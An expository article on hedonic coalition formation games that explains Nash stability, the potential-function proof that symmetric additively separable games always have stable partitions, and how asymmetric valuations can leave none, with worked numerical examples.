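# Potential Functions and Nash-Stable Coalitions in Symmetric and Asymmetric Hedonic Games

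## Coalition games in which agents care only about their own group

A hedonic game is a game-theoretic model of how agents form groups when each agent cares only about who is in its own group. The agents can be people, robots or software. Aziz and Savani's handbook chapter *Hedonic games* (2016) lists applications such as research teams, coalition governments and wireless devices that share out tasks.

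A coalition is a group of one or more agents. The outcome of the game is a partition, which puts every agent into exactly one coalition. The coalition containing all the agents is called the grand coalition. Each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to. It can compare any two of them, and ties are possible. Its comparisons are also consistent, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

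In a hedonic game, each agent's preferences depend only on the coalition it belongs to. Aziz and Savani give an example with agents 1, 2 and 3, who can split up in five ways. All three like being in a pair best, being alone second and being in a group of three least. Agent 1 is indifferent between the partition in which everyone is alone and the one in which 2 and 3 form a pair, because it is alone in both. The model therefore does not fit a firm that worries about its competitors merging.

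In a hedonic game, the agents also have no earnings to share, and the only question is which coalitions form. According to Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, game theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book have mostly taken coalitions as given and studied how their members should share what they earn together.

The idea goes back to Drèze and Greenberg (1980), who in *Hedonic Coalitions* gave each individual a utility that depended on the goods it consumed and the coalition it belonged to. They found that coalitions may have to transfer goods to one another before the economy reaches a Pareto optimum (a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing). They also asked when no individual would have both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions. Two papers some twenty years later left out the goods,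 so agents cared only about which coalition they belonged to. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, looked for partitions that no group of agents would want to abandon together, and showed that such a partition may not exist even under strong restrictions on preferences. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also considered agents who move one at a time, and introduced most of the notions of stability used below.

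### Additively separable games

A hedonic game in full generality is a large object. With $n$ agents, each agent belongs to $2^{n-1}$ possible coalitions, so in a game of ten agents each of them has to rank 512. Most of the theory therefore concerns a much more compact kind of game, the additively separable hedonic game, or ASHG. Here agent $i$ has a number $v_i(j)$ for every other agent $j$, positive if $i$ likes having $j$ around and negative if it does not. Its utility in a coalition $C$ is the sum

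$$u_i(C) = \sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} v_i(j).$$

An agent alone has utility 0. Ten agents now need only 90 numbers between them.

In an ASHG, $j$ is worth the same to $i$ whoever else is present, so the game cannot represent an agent who likes each of two others separately but not together. Agent 1 in Aziz and Savani's three-agent example has such preferences. It prefers being in a pair with either of the others to being alone, so $v_1(2)$ and $v_1(3)$ would both have to be positive. The group of three would then be its favourite, but agent 1 actually ranks it last.

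One can draw an ASHG as a weighted directed graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow of weight $v_i(j)$ from $i$ to $j$. If $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$ for every pair, the game is symmetric, and a single undirected edge can replace the two arrows. Symmetry does not make the agents interchangeable, since $a$ and $b$ can value each other at 3 while $a$ and $c$ value each other at −4.

Those two numbers come from the following symmetric game with four agents:

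| Pair | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 3 |
| $b, c$ | 2 |
| $c, d$ | 1 |
| $a, d$ | 0 |
| $b, d$ | −1 |
| $a, c$ | −4 |

Suppose $a$ is alone and the other three are together. Then $b$ has utility 2 − 1 = 1, $c$ has 2 + 1 = 3, and $a$ and $d$ have 0. Agent $b$ would get 3 by joining $a$. This is a Nash deviation, a move by one agent to another existing coalition or to being alone that raises the agent's own utility. If $b$ makes it, the partition becomes $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$, with utilities 3, 3, 1 and 1. Agent $c$'s utility falls by 2, but $b$ does not need $c$'s consent to leave.

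From there nobody wants to move. Agent $b$ would get 1 with $c$ and $d$, agent $c$ would get −2 with $a$ and $b$, and $a$ and $d$ would also end up below zero if they switched. A partition in which no agent has a Nash deviation is Nash-stable. Written out, $\pi$ is Nash-stable if

$$u_i(\pi(i)) \geq u_i(C \cup \{i\}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } C \in \pi \cup \{\emptyset\},$$

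where $\pi(i)$ is the coalition that contains $i$, and the empty set stands for the option of going off alone.

The agents in this definition are shortsighted. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, point out that an agent considering a move compares its current coalition with the one it would be in just after the move, and ignores how the others might react.

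Checking whether a given partition is Nash-stable is easy because it only requires comparing each agent's coalition with at most $n$ alternatives. Finding a stable partition by trying every partition is much harder because the number of partitions grows very fast with the number of agents. Hasan, Gorce and Altman (2014) note in *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* that ten agents already have 115,975 possible partitions.

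### Moves that need consent

Nash stability is demanding because it lets an agent leave its group and join any other without permission, which many real groups would require. The other standard stability notions for moves by a single agent also require the mover to gain, but differ in who can veto the move. An agent vetoes a move that would make it worse off.

If members of the coalition an agent wants to join can veto the move, a partition with no permitted moves left is individually stable. If members of the coalition it wants to leave have the veto instead, the partition is contractually Nash-stable. Sung and Dimitrov, who introduced this notion, illustrate it with criminal gangs, which are presumably easier to join than to leave. If both coalitions have a veto, the partition is contractually individually stable. Vetoes can only remove moves, so a Nash-stable partition satisfies all three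 conditions, and a partition that satisfies any of them is also contractually individually stable.

A partition is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new coalition in which each would be strictly better off.

A standard example with three agents, the "undesired guest" game, separates most of these. Agents 1 and 2 like each other and dislike agent 3, who likes them both. Suitable numbers are $v_1(2) = v_2(1) = 2$ and $v_1(3) = v_2(3) = -3$, with $v_3(1) = 1$ and $v_3(2) = 2$. The game is not symmetric. All five partitions are short enough to check by hand:

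| Partition | Nash | Individually | Contractually Nash | Contractually individually | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1\},\{2\},\{3\}$ | no | no | no | no | no |
| $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ | no | no | no | yes | no |
| $\{1\},\{2,3\}$ | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| $\{1,2,3\}$ | no | no | yes | yes | no |

In the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, agent 3 would go from 0 to 3 by joining the other two, so the partition is not Nash-stable. But agents 1 and 2 would each drop from 2 to −1 if agent 3 joined. If they can veto its entry, the partition is individually stable, because both are already in their favourite coalition and don't want to move. A veto on leaving would not help them, since agent 3 has no coalition partners to block its departure.

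The reverse holds for the grand coalition. Agents 1 and 2 each have utility −1 and would rather be alone. A veto on joining cannot stop an agent from moving to an empty coalition, but a veto on leaving can. If either agent 1 or agent 2 left, the other and agent 3 would both be worse off, so neither can leave under that veto.

The column for contractual individual stability has only one "no", which is typical. If neither the coalition an agent leaves nor the one it joins vetoes a move, the mover is better off and nobody is worse off. Each agent ranks $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, so it can move up its ranking at most $2^{n-1} - 1$ times. Sung and Dimitrov conclude that the agents together can make at most $n(2^{n-1} - 1)$ such moves, so every hedonic game has at least one contractually individually stable partition. This guarantee is rather weak, because in the undesired guest game even $\{1,3\},\{2\}$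 is stable in this sense, although agent 1 has −3 and cannot leave.

Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, treat a veto as the extreme case of a vote. A coalition could instead admit an agent if a majority of its members want it, or if the sum of their values for it is not negative. They work through a symmetric game with agents $a$ to $f$, starting from the partition $\{a,b,d\},\{c,e,f\}$. Agent $c$ has utility −1 and wants to be alone, but $f$ wants it to stay. Agent $e$ wants to join $a$, $b$ and $d$, but one of them does not want it. If members can veto both leaving and joining, neither $c$ nor $e$ can move, though a majority vote would let $e$ in. Without the veto on leaving, $c$ leaves, and the resulting partition $\{a,b,d\},\{c\},\{e,f\}$ is individually stable. Without any vetoes, that partition is not stable, but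 $\{a,b,d,e,f\},\{c\}$ is Nash-stable.

Core stability does not fit into this ordering, because it neither implies Nash stability nor follows from it. In the undesired guest game, $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is core-stable but not Nash-stable. In a symmetric six-agent game that Aziz and colleagues study, the partition $\{1,2\},\{3,4,5\},\{6\}$ gives the agents utilities of 6, 6, 10, 11, 9 and 0. This partition is Nash-stable because no agent gains by moving alone. Agents 1 and 3 come closest, and each would lose a point by its best move. The partition is not core-stable, because agents 1, 5 and 6 could form a coalition and raise their utilities from 6, 9 and 0 to 9, 10 and 11.

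### The same game as a choice of rooms

Hasan and colleagues turn any hedonic game into an ordinary strategic game, in which each player picks a strategy and the combination of strategies determines what everyone gets. They give the $n$ agents the same $n$ strategies, which can be thought of as identical rooms. Each agent picks a room, and the agents who pick the same room form a coalition.

In a strategic game, a pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player would gain by switching while the others keep their strategies. In the room game, a switch is a move to another coalition or to an empty room. An agent that shares its room can always move to an empty one, because the $n$ agents then occupy at most $n - 1$ of the $n$ rooms. An agent that is already alone may find every other room taken, but moving to an empty room would still leave it alone. So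 the agents' room choices form a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when the resulting partition is Nash-stable. Several choices of rooms give the same partition. For instance, the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ corresponds to six of them, since the pair can take any of three rooms and agent 3 either of the two that remain. Because the rooms are identical, either all six are equilibria or none is.

Gairing and Savani compare hedonic games with party affiliation games, in which agents have the same kind of symmetric values but only two coalitions, the "parties", to choose from. An agent who dislikes everybody can always choose to be alone in a hedonic game, but not in a party affiliation game.

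Not every hedonic game has a Nash-stable partition, and the table above shows that the undesired guest game has none. This is consistent with John Nash's 1950 proof that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, because in his theorem players may randomize, choosing each strategy with some probability. The room game always has an equilibrium of this kind. If every agent picks its room uniformly at random, each room offers any given agent the same distribution of companions, so the agent cannot do better by favouring one room over another, whatever its values are.

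In the undesired guest game, agent 3 then has an expected utility of 1, and agents 1 and 2 have −1/3 each. The draw puts all three in one room with probability 1/9 and in three separate rooms with probability 2/9, and each of the three ways to have a pair and a loner also has probability 2/9. In every case, some agent wants to move after seeing who is in which room. The equilibrium is based on what the agents expect before the draw, whereas a partition is Nash-stable only if no agent wants to move after it. Nash's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a hedonic game has a stable partition, because that requires a pure equilibrium.

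### When stability is trivial

Two kinds of ASHG have an obvious Nash-stable partition. If no value is negative, the grand coalition is Nash-stable, because an agent can only leave to be alone, which is worth 0, and every agent already gets at least 0. If no value is positive, the partition in which everyone is alone is Nash-stable, because joining another agent gives an agent at most 0. Gairing and Savani note both cases for symmetric games, but they also hold without symmetry, because each argument depends only on a single agent's own values.

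Interesting games therefore contain both positive and negative values. The four-agent game and the undesired guest game both do, but only the four-agent game has a Nash-stable partition. Unlike the undesired guest game, it is symmetric, and Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric ASHG has a Nash-stable partition.

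## Why symmetric valuations guarantee a Nash-stable partition

The theorem of Bogomolnaia and Jackson has a short proof that follows a single number as agents move. In a symmetric game, let $v(i,j)$ be the value that $i$ and $j$ both place on being together, and add up the values of all pairs that share a coalition:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \sum_{C \in \pi} \; \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq C} v(i,j).$$

Hanaka, Kiya and colleagues (2019) note in *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* that welfare, the sum of all agents' utilities, is twice this number, because each pair's value counts towards the utility of both its members.

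Now suppose agent $i$ leaves coalition $A$ and joins coalition $B$, which may be empty. Any two other agents are together after the move exactly if they were together before it, so only the pairs that contain $i$ can change $\Phi$. Before the move, those pairs contributed

$$\sum_{j \in A,\, j \neq i} v(i,j) = u_i(A),$$

and after it they contribute

$$\sum_{j \in B} v(i,j) = u_i(B \cup \{i\}).$$

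Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before}) = u_i(B \cup \{i\}) - u_i(A).$$

The right-hand side is the mover's own gain, so every Nash deviation raises $\Phi$, and the agents can never return to a partition they have left. Since there are finitely many partitions, the deviations must eventually stop, and the partition where they stop is Nash-stable.

The proof relies on symmetry to equate the pair values with $i$'s utility. If $i$ and $j$ valued each other differently, $\Phi$ could still contain only one number for the pair, and that number could not match both valuations.

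One can also prove this without moves, by picking a partition with the highest possible $\Phi$. If an agent could gain by moving, the move would produce a partition with a higher $\Phi$, which is impossible. Suksompong (2018) uses this argument in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, for a wider class of games in which larger groups can also have a common value. The proof with moves is more informative because it shows how agents could reach a stable partition by themselves. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022), in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, point out that methods for computing a stable partition tend to assume a central authority that collects everyone's preferences and enforces the result. Here the agents can start from any partition and move in any order, and they need not choose their best move as long as each move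 benefits the agent who makes it. They will eventually reach a stable partition, but in some games this takes exponentially many moves.

### Three agents, step by step

Removing $d$ from the four-agent game leaves agents $a$, $b$ and $c$, with values $v(a,b) = 3$, $v(b,c) = 2$ and $v(a,c) = -4$.

In the grand coalition, $\Phi$ is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Agent $a$ has utility 3 − 4 = −1, so it gains 1 by leaving to be alone, and $\Phi$ rises to 2, the value of the remaining pair $b, c$. Agent $b$ now has 2 and would get 3 with $a$, so it moves and gains 1, and $\Phi$ rises to 3. The resulting partition $\{a,b\},\{c\}$ is Nash-stable. Agent $c$ has 0 and would get 2 − 4 = −2 by joining the other two. Agents $a$ and $b$ each have 3. Either would get 0 alone, and moving to join $c$ would give $a$ −4 or $b$ 2.

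The agents could have taken a shorter route. Agent $c$ also has a negative utility in the grand coalition, −2, and if $c$ had left first, the agents would have reached the same stable partition in one move, with $\Phi$ rising by 2. All the possible moves in this game fit in a small table:

| Partition | $\Phi$ | Nash deviations and the mover's gain | Most moves possible from here |
|---|---|---|---|
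| $\{a,c\},\{b\}$ | −4 | $a$ or $c$ goes off alone (4), $b$ joins both (5), $c$ joins $b$ (6), $a$ joins $b$ (7) | 3 |
| $\{a\},\{b\},\{c\}$ | 0 | $b$ and $c$ pair up (2), $a$ and $b$ pair up (3) | 2 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1 | $a$ leaves (1), $c$ leaves (2) | 2 |
| $\{a\},\{b,c\}$ | 2 | $b$ joins $a$ (1) | 1 |
| $\{a,b\},\{c\}$ | 3 | none | 0 |

In each row, adding a mover's gain to $\Phi$ gives the $\Phi$ of the partition that the move leads to.

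### What a move does to everyone else

$\Phi$ is half of welfare, so welfare rises by twice the mover's gain. The mover accounts for half of that rise, so the other agents together gain as much as the mover does. Brandt and colleagues split the change in welfare after a move into the changes for the mover, the coalition it joins and the coalition it leaves. In a symmetric game, the agents in the new coalition gain what the mover gets from them, and the agents in the old coalition lose what the mover got from them, so their combined net gain equals the mover's.

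Some of the other agents can still be worse off after a move. In the four-agent game, $b$ gained 2 when it left $c$ and $d$ to join $a$. Agent $a$ gained 3 and $d$ gained 1, but $c$ lost 2, so the other three gained 2 in total.

Without symmetry, a move can hurt the other agents more than it helps the mover. In the undesired guest game, welfare falls from 4 to 1 if agent 3 joins the other two.

### Potential games

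Robert Rosenthal used a similar argument in 1973 for what are now called congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers can choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. If all three take the same road, each needs 30 minutes. Rosenthal's function adds up the times the drivers would need if they joined their roads one at a time, which gives 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. If one driver switches to the empty road, the sum becomes 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. The sum falls by 20, the number of minutes that driver saves.

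The calculation works because any driver on a road can count as the last to arrive. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026) stress in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* that arguments like Rosenthal's depend on this anonymity, meaning that costs depend on how many users there are, not who they are.

In a hedonic game, an agent's utility depends on who else is in its coalition, but one can build $\Phi$ in the same way. The members of a coalition arrive one at a time, and we add up each newcomer's utility on arrival. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ arrive in that order, the sum is 0 + 3 + (2 − 4) = 1. In the opposite order it is 0 + 2 + (3 − 4) = 1. Symmetry makes the order irrelevant, so we can always treat an agent who is about to leave as the last to have arrived, and its departure lowers the sum by exactly its own utility. In the undesired guest game, the order matters. The sum is 1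 if agent 3 joins agent 1, but −3 if agent 1 joins agent 3.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned such arguments into a general theory in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. Their theory is about strategic games, and the room game lets us apply it to hedonic games. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning* (2021) contains the existence theorem in this form.

A potential is a function $P$ that assigns a number to each combination of strategies. Suppose player $i$ switches strategy while the others keep theirs, and write $\Delta u_i$ for the change in $i$'s utility and $\Delta P$ for the change in the potential. The main kinds differ in how closely $\Delta P$ has to track $\Delta u_i$:

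- $P$ is an exact potential if $\Delta P = \Delta u_i$ for every possible switch by every player.
- $P$ is a weighted potential if each player $i$ has a fixed positive weight $w_i$ such that $\Delta u_i = w_i \, \Delta P$.
- $P$ is a generalized ordinal potential if $\Delta P > 0$ whenever $\Delta u_i > 0$.

An exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also a generalized ordinal potential. The function $\Phi$ is an exact potential, and welfare is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1/2.

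A much weaker condition than an exact potential is enough to prove that a stable partition exists. A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of moves in which each mover gains is finite. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has this property if and only if it has a generalized ordinal potential.

As with $\Phi$, if $P$ rises with every improving move, no state can repeat, and there are finitely many states, so every sequence of improving moves ends. Conversely, suppose that every sequence of improving moves ends. Let the score of each state be minus the length of the longest such sequence that starts there. If an improving move leads from $s$ to $s'$, the longest sequence from $s$ is at least one move longer than the longest from $s'$, so the move raises the score. The score is therefore a generalized ordinal potential.

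The last column of the three-agent table lists these scores without the minus sign. From top to bottom, the scores are −3, −2, −2, −1 and 0, while $\Phi$ is −4, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both rise with every Nash deviation, but only the increase in $\Phi$ shows how much the mover gains.

Alimi and colleagues find a potential of the looser kind for a game of bakers and millers, in which each agent wants the other trade to make up as large a share of its coalition as possible. When an agent gains by moving, the potential rises by the same amount as the logarithm of that agent's utility, with utility measured as the size of the agent's coalition divided by the number of members in the agent's own trade.

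### Only symmetric games have an exact potential

When a series of moves brings players back to where they started, an exact potential must return to its starting value, so the movers' gains and losses must add up to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if this sum is zero for every cycle of four moves in which two players take turns switching between two strategies each while everyone else stays put.

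Their paper covers strategic games in general, but applying the test to the room game shows which additively separable hedonic games have an exact potential. The result below follows from their theorem, though they do not state it.

Put agents $i$ and $j$ together in the left one of two rooms, and let $j$ walk away from $i$ twice, with $i$ following each time:

| Move | Afterwards | Mover's gain |
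|---|---|---|
| $j$ goes to the right room | apart | $-v_j(i)$ |
| $i$ goes to the right room | together | $+v_i(j)$ |
| $j$ goes back to the left room | apart | $-v_j(i)$ |
| $i$ goes back to the left room | together | $+v_i(j)$ |

The gains add up to

$$2\,\bigl(v_i(j) - v_j(i)\bigr),$$

or minus that amount if the agents go round in the opposite direction. The sum is zero only if $i$ and $j$ value each other equally.

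Other agents in the two rooms make no difference, because each of the two movers crosses over once and comes back once, losing on the way back whatever it gained from them on the way out. An additively separable hedonic game therefore has an exact potential only if its valuations are symmetric, meaning $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$ for every pair. When they are symmetric, $\Phi$ is an exact potential.

If the potential depends only on the partition, the same conclusion follows in one step. When $i$ and $j$ are each alone, $i$ joining $j$ leads to the same partition as $j$ joining $i$. The potential would have to rise by $v_i(j)$ in the first case and by $v_j(i)$ in the second, so the two values must be equal. The cycle of four moves is needed for the room game because a function on that game could give different numbers to the left and right rooms.

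A game without an exact potential may still have a potential of another kind, as four games with two agents show:

| $v_1(2)$ | $v_2(1)$ | Strongest kind of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | exact |
| 2 | 1 | weighted |
| 1 | 0 | generalized ordinal |
| 1 | −1 | none |

In the game with values 2 and 1, the function that equals 1 when the agents are together and 0 when they are apart is a weighted potential with weights 2 and 1. This game is equivalent to a symmetric game in which agent 1 measures utility in smaller units. Larger symmetric games also still have a Nash-stable partition after such a rescaling.

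With values 1 and 0, the same function is a generalized ordinal potential, because it rises whenever agent 1 gains by joining agent 2, and agent 2 is always indifferent. It is not a weighted potential for any choice of weights. Agent 2's two moves in the four-move cycle would have to leave the potential unchanged, while both of agent 1's moves would raise it, so it could not return to its starting value.

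With values 1 and −1, every move in the cycle benefits the agent who makes it. The two agents can therefore repeat the cycle forever, so not even a generalized ordinal potential exists.

### The best partition is stable, and so are some bad ones

Since welfare is $2\Phi$, a partition that maximizes welfare also maximizes $\Phi$ and is Nash-stable. If an organizer assigned everyone to such a partition, nobody would have a reason to leave their coalition, but finding one is computationally hard in general.

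Game theorists use two ratios to compare stable outcomes with the best possible one. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) defines the price of stability as the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy divides by the welfare of the worst equilibrium instead. In symmetric additively separable games whose highest welfare is positive, the price of stability is 1.

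The price of anarchy has no upper limit. Consider a symmetric game with four agents and the following values:

| Pairs | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| $a, b$ and $c, d$ | 1 |
| $a, c$ and $b, d$ | 100 |
| $a, d$ and $b, c$ | −100 |

The best partition is $\{a,c\},\{b,d\}$, in which each agent has a utility of 100 and welfare is 400. But $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ is also Nash-stable, although each agent has a utility of only 1 and welfare is 4. Agent $a$ values $c$ at 100 and $d$ at −100, so it would get 0 by joining them. The same is true of the other three agents if they switch coalitions. The grand coalition is Nash-stable as well, because each agent gets 1 + 100 − 100 = 1 there and would get 0 alone. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the welfare gap between the best and worst stable partitions arbitrarily large.

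A Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game is a local maximum of $\Phi$, so no single move can raise $\Phi$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the stable partition is unique, or that agents who move one at a time will reach a good one. To get from $\{a,b\},\{c,d\}$ to the best partition, the agents would have to pass through a worse one, so no agent wants to move first.

A Nash equilibrium of a potential game is a local optimum of the potential, but not necessarily a global one. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning* omits this distinction and states that the equilibrium results in an optimum. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, corrects the same point in an earlier conference version of the work.

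Hasan's paper also shows how a coordinator can use payments to make valuations symmetric. In federated learning, participants train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Participants with very different data can do better in separate coalitions, each with its own model. A coordinator earns money from the models and pays the participants. Hasan assigns one number to each pair, and the coordinator sets payments so that, after costs, both members receive this number in full whenever they are in the same coalition. The actual benefit of a coalition may be asymmetric or depend on more than pairs, but the participants' utilities are symmetric and additive, so a Nash-stable partition must exist.

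Hasan compared this rule with dividing each coalition's surplus equally among its members, in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Under the pairwise rule, the participants reached the highest welfare possible on the estimated coalition values in all five instances. Three of the five had no Nash-stable partition under equal division. The sample is small, but it shows that a rule that looks fair can leave the participants with no stable outcome.

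A similar change would stabilize the undesired guest game. If each pair used payments to split its joint value equally, agents 1 and 2 would still value each other at 2, agents 1 and 3 would value each other at −1, and agents 2 and 3 would value each other at −1/2. Every partition would have the same total welfare as before, but agent 3 would no longer want to join the other two, so $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ would be Nash-stable. Hedonic games in the strict sense do not allow such payments.

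The price of stability is 1 only if welfare means the sum of the agents' utilities. In Hasan's model, the coordinator may keep part of the surplus. If welfare includes the coordinator's share, welfare is no longer proportional to $\Phi$, and Hasan shows that the welfare loss in stable partitions is then unbounded unless further conditions hold.

Nash welfare is based on the product of the agents' utilities rather than their sum, so it is zero if any agent has zero utility. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) contains a symmetric four-agent game in which the partition with the highest Nash welfare is not even individually stable. This happens, for example, when $a$, $b$ and $c$ value one another at 1, $b$ and $d$ value each other at 1, and $d$ has a mutual value of −4 with both $a$ and $c$. Among the partitions that give no agent negative utility, $\{a,c\},\{b,d\}$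 has the highest product, 1. But $b$ gains by leaving $d$ to join $a$ and $c$, who also gain. The move raises the sum of utilities from 4 to 6, but it leaves $d$ alone with utility 0, so the product falls to 0.

Nash welfare does guarantee a weaker kind of stability. According to the same paper, if a symmetric game has a partition with positive Nash welfare, any partition whose Nash welfare is within a finite factor of the maximum is contractually Nash-stable. Such a partition gives every agent positive utility, so each agent has at least one companion whom it likes and who, by symmetry, likes it back and would veto its departure. The paper reports no known stability guarantee for partitions whose ordinary sum of utilities is only close to the maximum.

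### Groups that leave together

Even a partition with the highest possible welfare may not be core-stable, because $\Phi$ need not rise when several agents move together. The symmetric six-agent game of Aziz and colleagues is a good example. Its values are:

| Pairs | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 1, 6 | 5 |
| 1, 3 and 3, 5 and 1, 5 | 4 |
| all other pairs | −33 |

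Once agents 1, 5 and 6 have left the Nash-stable partition $\{1,2\},\{3,4,5\},\{6\}$ to form their own coalition, another group has a reason to leave, and then another:

| Partition | Utilities of agents 1 to 6 | Group that wants to leave | Its members' utilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\},\{3,4,5\},\{6\}$ | 6, 6, 10, 11, 9, 0 | 1, 5, 6 | 9, 10, 11 |
| $\{1,5,6\},\{2\},\{3,4\}$ | 9, 0, 6, 6, 10, 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 9 |
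| $\{1,2,3\},\{4\},\{5,6\}$ | 10, 11, 9, 0, 6, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 10, 11, 9 |

After the third group leaves, the agents are back in the first partition. $\Phi$ is 21 in all three partitions, the maximum for these agents. All three are therefore Nash-stable and have the highest possible welfare, yet groups could keep leaving in this way forever.

When agents 1, 5 and 6 form their coalition, they gain 3, 1 and 11, a total of 15. The agents they leave behind, 2, 3 and 4, lose 6, 4 and 5, also 15 in total. A single mover in a symmetric game cannot gain while the others lose the same total, because it loses exactly as much as its old companions do when it leaves them. When a group moves, each pair that comes together adds its value to the gains of two movers, so all the movers can gain even if the relationships they leave behind are worth as much in total as their new ones.

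This game has no core-stable partition. Any agent in the same coalition as somebody it values at −33 would rather be alone. Without such pairs, the largest possible coalitions are the three in the table and $\{1,3,5\}$. If one of the three in the table forms, the next group in the cycle wants to leave, however the remaining agents arrange themselves. If none of the three forms, no agent gets more than 8, but agents 1, 2 and 3 could get 10, 11 and 9 by forming a coalition. Suksompong credits Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez with discovering that symmetric additively separable games can lack a core-stable partition.

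## How asymmetric valuations can leave no Nash-stable partition

Two agents are enough for a game without a Nash-stable partition. Suppose agent β wants to be with α, but α wants to be alone, so $v_\beta(\alpha) > 0$ and $v_\alpha(\beta) < 0$. Neither of the two possible partitions is Nash-stable, because β gains by joining α when they are apart, and α gains by leaving when they are together. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) call this game "run-and-chase" in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*. The undesired guest game has the same conflict, with agent 3 chasing the other two.

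A stable partition would exist if either agent could veto the other's moves. If α could refuse to let β in, the partition with both agents alone would be stable, and if β could refuse to let α go, the pair would be stable.

### Where the potential argument fails

Suppose α values β at −2 and β values α at 1. The two possible moves have these effects:

| Move | Mover's gain | Change for the other agent | Change in welfare |
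|---|---|---|---|
| β joins α | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| α leaves β | 2 | −1 | 1 |

When β joins α, β's utility rises from 0 to 1, but welfare falls from 0 to −1. In a symmetric game, α would also gain 1, so welfare would rise by 2.

The existence proof for symmetric games needs a single number for each pair of players, but here that number would have to be 1 when β moves and −2 when α moves.

The partition with the highest welfare is no longer guaranteed to be Nash stable either. With these values, both agents are alone in that partition, and β wants to join α. If the values were −1 and 2 instead, the pair would have the highest welfare, 1, and α would want to leave.

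### Matching pennies with rooms

Now let the values be −1 for α and 1 for β, and let each agent choose one of two rooms. The first number in each cell is α's utility and the second is β's:

| | β goes left | β goes right |
|---|---|---|
| α goes left | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| α goes right | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

This game is equivalent to matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a penny from the other if the sides match and loses a penny if they differ. Doubling every utility in the table, then adding 1 to α's and subtracting 1 from β's, gives those payoffs, and these changes don't affect which room an agent prefers.

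The game has one equilibrium, in which both agents choose each room with probability 1/2. Suppose β goes left with probability $q$. Agent α then expects $-q$ in the left room and $-(1-q)$ in the right one. If $q$ were above 1/2, α would always go right, and β would then always go right too, which contradicts $q$ being above 1/2. The same reasoning rules out a $q$ below 1/2 and applies to α's probabilities. The agents end up together half the time, so α expects −1/2 and β expects 1/2. Changing the sizes of the two values changes these expected utilities but not the probabilities.

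A randomized choice makes sense if each agent must choose an office before knowing where the other is going. Suppose α and β each pick one of two offices every morning and have to stay there until evening. If both choose at random, they share an office on about half of the days. Agent α would do better alone every day, but it cannot arrange this because β could learn and follow any predictable pattern.

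As in the undesired guest game, some agent wants to move once the rooms are known, so the lottery is of little use to an organizer who needs one lasting assignment. Each draw places α either wholly inside or wholly outside β's coalition. The agents also gain nothing by randomizing. As long as β picks each room half the time, α expects −1/2 in either room and would lose nothing by always going left. The equal odds matter only because they keep the other agent from gaining by favoring one room.

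### Splitting a valuation into two parts

One can separate the part of a valuation that causes this trouble from the part that does not. For each pair of agents, let

$$s_{ij} = \frac{v_i(j) + v_j(i)}{2}, \qquad k_{ij} = \frac{v_i(j) - v_j(i)}{2}.$$

The valuations split as $v_i(j) = s_{ij} + k_{ij}$, where the symmetric part satisfies $s_{ij} = s_{ji}$ and the skew part satisfies $k_{ij} = -k_{ji}$. In the two-agent game with values −1 and 1, the symmetric part is 0, so the game is purely skew. With values −2 and 1, the symmetric part is −1/2, and the skew part is −3/2 for α and 3/2 for β.

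The skew part has no effect on welfare, because whatever it gives to one member of a pair it takes from the other. Welfare is therefore twice the sum of $s_{ij}$ over all pairs that share a coalition, whether or not the game is symmetric. If agent $i$ moves from coalition $A$ to coalition $B$, its gain is

$$\Delta u_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W + \Bigl(\sum_{j \in B} k_{ij} - \sum_{j \in A,\, j \neq i} k_{ij}\Bigr),$$

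where $\Delta W$ is the change in welfare. In a symmetric game the bracket is zero, and this is the potential argument again. Otherwise, an agent can gain from a move that lowers welfare if the bracket is large enough. When agent 3 joins the other two in the undesired guest game, welfare falls by 3, which contributes −3/2 to agent 3's gain. The skew part contributes 9/2, so agent 3 gains 3.

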